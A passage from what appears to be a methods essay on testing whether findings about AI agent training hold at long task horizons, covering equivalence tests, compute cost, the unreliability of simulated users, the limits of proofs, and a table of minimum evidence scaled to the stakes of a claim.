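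Claiming that a finding still holds in long tasks requires as much care as claiming that it fails. Podstawski warns that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two methods are equivalent. With 500 comparisons per method at each horizon, about the size of REFUEL's test, the 95% interval for a change in the gap between two methods from one horizon to another is roughly ±9 percentage points. Researchers should state in advance how large a change they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval falls within that range.

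### Cost, simulated users and proofs

Long runs require a lot of compute. The largest models that Park and colleagues trained took eight days each, and the compute required limited their scaling experiments to four seeds. Adding shorter horizons to a long test takes fairly little extra compute. If compute is proportional to length, episodes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 turns together use less than one episode of 16. Researchers can also look for an effect in small tasks and use the more compute-intensive system only to confirm it.

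Raising an agent's step limit alone is a poor use of compute. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), rewards levelled off at limits of roughly 20 to 60 steps, depending on the benchmark, while the compute needed for each training step kept rising in proportion to the limit.

Another objection is that long conversations usually require simulated users, which may be unreliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

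An error that is the same at every horizon would cancel when researchers compared the gaps. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. If the longer tasks are also harder, the error will change with length and could look like an effect of the horizon.

Existing checks don't reliably catch bad user simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten kinds of fault into simulators, such as approving broken work or ignoring the user's goal. None of four existing sets of checks detected more than six. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, which is especially serious when a test compares two methods.

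Researchers can reduce the problem by using several simulators and by testing with people at the shortest and longest horizons. For some findings, they can avoid it by using code or game tasks, which involve no user. If none of this is possible, the claim should cover only the simulator they used.

A proof can sometimes replace an experiment. A counterexample is enough to show that a general finding *broke*, but a proof that a finding *held* applies only to tasks that meet its assumptions, which still have to be checked. A worst-case proof also doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. For example, errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, but they didn't in the simulated walker described earlier.

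### Matching the evidence to the use

Requiring every test for every claim would be wasteful, so the requirements should rise with the harm an error could do. A wrong guess about which method to prototype may set a project back a week, while a wrong assumption in a medical system could injure someone.

| Use of the claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing a method to prototype | The one-step result and a list of assumptions that the long task breaks |
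| Publishing a general claim about long tasks | A proof, or a matched test at three or more horizons with equal tuning and several training runs per method |
| Reusing a learned reward | New policies trained from scratch with different seeds, algorithms and lengths of training |
| Deploying a system to the public | A matched test that includes the intended task, an outcome measure independent of the reward, and trials with real users |
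| Acting where mistakes are irreversible | All the evidence required for deployment, a repeat by an independent team, and tests at the full length of the task |

Tests at full length are necessary because an effect can be very hard to detect at a shorter horizon. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake and another has a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. Over 20 steps, their success rates are 100% and 98%, a gap that a small experiment could easily miss. Over 200 steps, the second agent's success rate falls to 82%.
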